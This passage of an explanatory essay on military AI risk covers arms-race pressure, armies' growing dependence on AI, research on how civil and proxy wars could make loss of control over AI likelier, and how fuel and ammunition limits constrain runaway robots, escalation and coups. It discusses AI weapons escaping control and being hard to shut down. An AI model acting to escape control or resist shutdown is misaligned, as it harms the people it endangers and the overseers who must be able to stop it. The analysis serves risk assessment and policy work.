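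Competition makes it hard for one army to hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in command as "increasingly essential" to military strength. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn that a state that lost control of its AI in a rush for superiority would endanger every other state. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal force, notes in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that Hegseth has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed" while Congress moves more slowly.

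Armies can come to depend on AI even where the rules keep a person involved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that "human in the loop" once implied hands-on remote control but increasingly means a person pressing a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. People also lose skills they don't practise. If AI planned an army's supplies for ten years, few of its officers might still know how to plan them without it.

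However, armies have switched off automated weapons they stopped trusting. The United States effectively took Patriot out of the 2003 invasion after the second shootdown. CNAS says slow bureaucracy, slow purchasing and resistance to change hold back military AI, so deep dependence may take a long time to develop. But Patriot was relatively easy to give up because the coalition controlled the skies and Iraq turned out to have no more ballistic missiles to fire at it. A fleet under constant attack from drone swarms might not be able to give up its automated weapons. Armies could find out how dependent they are by holding regular exercises with their AI switched off.

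### Wars between smaller powers

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers such as the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues examine civil wars, proxy wars and other wars in which great powers do not fight each other directly. They cite 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

They argue that these wars could make a loss of control over AI more likely and more harmful. An army that fears defeat may deploy a system before it is safe. A government that has lost many of its officials may hand intelligence or command work to AI, with too few people left to supervise it. If a system goes wrong in a war zone, outsiders may not notice or be able to tell what caused the damage, and they may be unable to reach the system safely to shut it down.

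Kempkey and colleagues call this hypothesis the "most speculative" of the three they examine, and they don't try to quantify the risk. They also explain why the effect might be small or even reversed. A commander in danger may prefer a familiar weapon to one that might fail, and safety measures may reduce performance only slightly. AI could improve a weak government's record-keeping, and satellite images could help outsiders see what is happening. The argument also assumes that the armies in these wars will obtain AI capable enough to escape control. Kempkey and colleagues make a better-supported case that small wars can draw in great powers, which would link those wars to the danger of machine-speed escalation.

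### Fuel, ammunition and repairs

Most robots in service today could not fight for more than a few hours without human help. After a Vampire drone drops its bombs, someone has to load more bombs and change its battery. A Harpy can attack only once, and ground robots break down or get stuck in mud. None of these machines can make ammunition or replace its worn parts.

These limits cap the damage. If all 1,000 robots in fleet B were drones with two bombs each, they could make at most 2,000 attacks before reloading. If one bomb in four killed one person, 500 people would die. That would be far worse than any accident with an automated weapon so far, but a large army could survive it.

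Defences can greatly reduce the number of deaths. In September 2025 Russia launched about 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine in one night, by Ukraine's count, and fewer than ten people died. But Ukraine was expecting attacks and stopped most of the drones. An army's own drones might start from inside its bases, next to fuel, ammunition and sleeping soldiers.

This limit is much less reassuring for a nuclear weapon, which needs to work only once, or for malicious software, which needs no fuel of its own. CNAS cites NotPetya, a Russian computer worm that spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage. Similar software could spread through a fleet of robots, though each robot would still need a charged battery to move.

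Physical limits such as fuel and ammunition constrain a runaway robot much more than they constrain escalation, a coup or an army's dependence on AI. Supplies run out only if people stop providing them. If drones started a war, ordinary forces could continue it after the drones were empty. Plotters who held the army's depots could refuel their robots, and a coup might succeed within hours, before the robots needed refuelling. An army that depended on its AI would keep the machines running itself.

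Runaway robots may come to depend less on people to load their bombs and change their batteries. That work is dangerous near the front, so armies have a good reason to automate it. Each task they automate would let a robot that had escaped control keep fighting for longer.
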